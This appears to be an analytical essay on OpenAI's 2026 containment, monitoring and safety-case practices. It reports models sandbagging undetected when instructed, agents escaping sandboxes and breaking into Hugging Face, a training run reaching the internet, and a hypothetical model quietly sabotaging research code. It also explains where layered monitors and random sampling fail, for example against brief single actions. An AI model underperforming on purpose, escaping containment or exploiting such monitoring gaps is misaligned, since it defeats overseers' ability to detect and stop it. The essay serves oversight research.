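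OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is a demanding test if the models do their best, but the company had already found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, at least when instructed to. If no model escapes, the sandbox may be secure, or the models may have held back.

### What the monitoring figures show

OpenAI described its monitoring in more detail on 29 October. Diario TI reports that small classifiers called activation probes first look for worrying patterns inside the model as it runs. They pass suspicious cases to a second model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then examine the full history and run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before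 the system decides whether to alert a person.

Because the probes may miss new kinds of misbehaviour, the system also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. If the probes miss a problem that appears in k separate pieces of activity, the chance that the second model receives at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 5% for a single piece and about 95% for 60. Random checks therefore protect well against a long campaign like July's, as long as the second model detects the problem in the activity it receives, but they protect poorly against one brief and damaging action.

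When OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through the new system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes staff would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before" they could reach external services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

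These figures are OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that the company has published no independent check of them. OpenAI had also studied the attack closely before it ran the replay, so its engineers knew what they needed to catch. The recorded agents could not change their behaviour in response to the monitors. Even if the July attack were a random sample of possible attacks, detecting that single attack would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 95%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

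The September incident is better evidence because it happened while the monitors were running. On September 20, a model in training reached the internet from its isolated environment. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this let the team investigate during the run.

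However, the run should not have gone on for long. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that, according to OpenAI's report on the incident, the run did not stop automatically as staff had expected, people were confused about whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. It took at most 15 minutes to notice the problem and about 165 minutes in total to stop the run. This delay closely resembles the late stop command that Carlucci and colleagues had described three months earlier.

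A delay that long would have left plenty of time in July, when more than a day passed between the escape and the break-in at Hugging Face, but the same delay might be too long next time. One detected escape is also not enough to estimate how many the monitors miss.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job needs permission every time it requests output from a model. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request. Engineers have long used this principle in trains whose brakes come on when the driver lets go of a handle. Control Room should largely solve the problem of carrying out a decision to stop, but a person or a monitor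 still has to make that decision in time.

### How far these are safety cases

OpenAI's criteria for stopping training are the part of its practices closest to the defensible argument that Feakins and colleagues expect of a safety case. An unanswered alert, a single veto or a newly discovered flaw can each halt a run. It matters that these conditions are written down in advance, because people under pressure to finish a run might otherwise argue that an alert can wait. OpenAI has also shown that it will stop training even when doing so sets back its work. It wrote in August that its new security standards had already caused great expense and delay to its research.

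The treatment of hazards is weaker. OpenAI organised its guidelines by safeguard rather than by hazard, so a team could describe its training, containment and monitoring thoroughly and still overlook a hazard that none of them addresses well. Transformer gives the example of a model that quietly sabotages the code researchers use for their experiments. The model could do this without leaving its sandbox, and the sabotage might look like ordinary mistakes.

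Outsiders also can't easily judge how good the arguments are. Under the guidelines, internal oversight bodies and auditors can see the safety cases, while the public receives the conclusions of investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI judges at each stage whether its protections are "sufficient" for a model's abilities and access. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, two careful reviewers could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a training run should go ahead.

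According to Raj, every research job in which a model works as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI says the code for these jobs is decentralised and changes often. The SMIRK team produced 34 documents and other items for one pedestrian detector that never changed. OpenAI could hardly produce that much for each experiment, so many jobs presumably share a safety case or have a short one. Sharing is reasonable if the jobs are alike, but someone has to notice when a new job doesn't fit the shared argument.

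The dissent report is a good answer to Nancy Leveson's worry that people writing a safety case will look only for favourable evidence. It resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues had proposed, but they wanted independent experts to write it. At OpenAI, the author of the dissent and the leaders who can veto a run all work for the company. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, must satisfy a regulator that gains nothing when the reactor starts. OpenAI has more internal challenge than Uber had in 2018, but nobody outside the company can refuse permission for a run.

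### Shared standards and limits on capability

A company that paused its training while rivals continued might lose customers to them. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common standards to reduce that risk. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how far AI can surpass people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

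The proposal follows a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gave each one a probability pᵢ before seeing it, the perplexity is

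(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges the figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has one of 10^(100/125), or about 6.3, and looks much better even though it predicts the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

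Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious limitation because developers improve such reasoning through reinforcement learning, the stage of training for which OpenAI now wants safety cases. A model could become much more capable at that stage without crossing a perplexity threshold, so the other evaluations would have to detect the change. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time, but InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

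By early December 2026, little was public about any industry body that would write or enforce such standards. OpenAI's proposal names no such body and sets no ceiling on capability. It does not specify what role governments would play, and it treats how far AI should exceed human intelligence as a question for society. The proposal appeared a few hours after Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development.

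In October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It noted that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. But AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so a company could still ignore the resulting standards if it found them too expensive.
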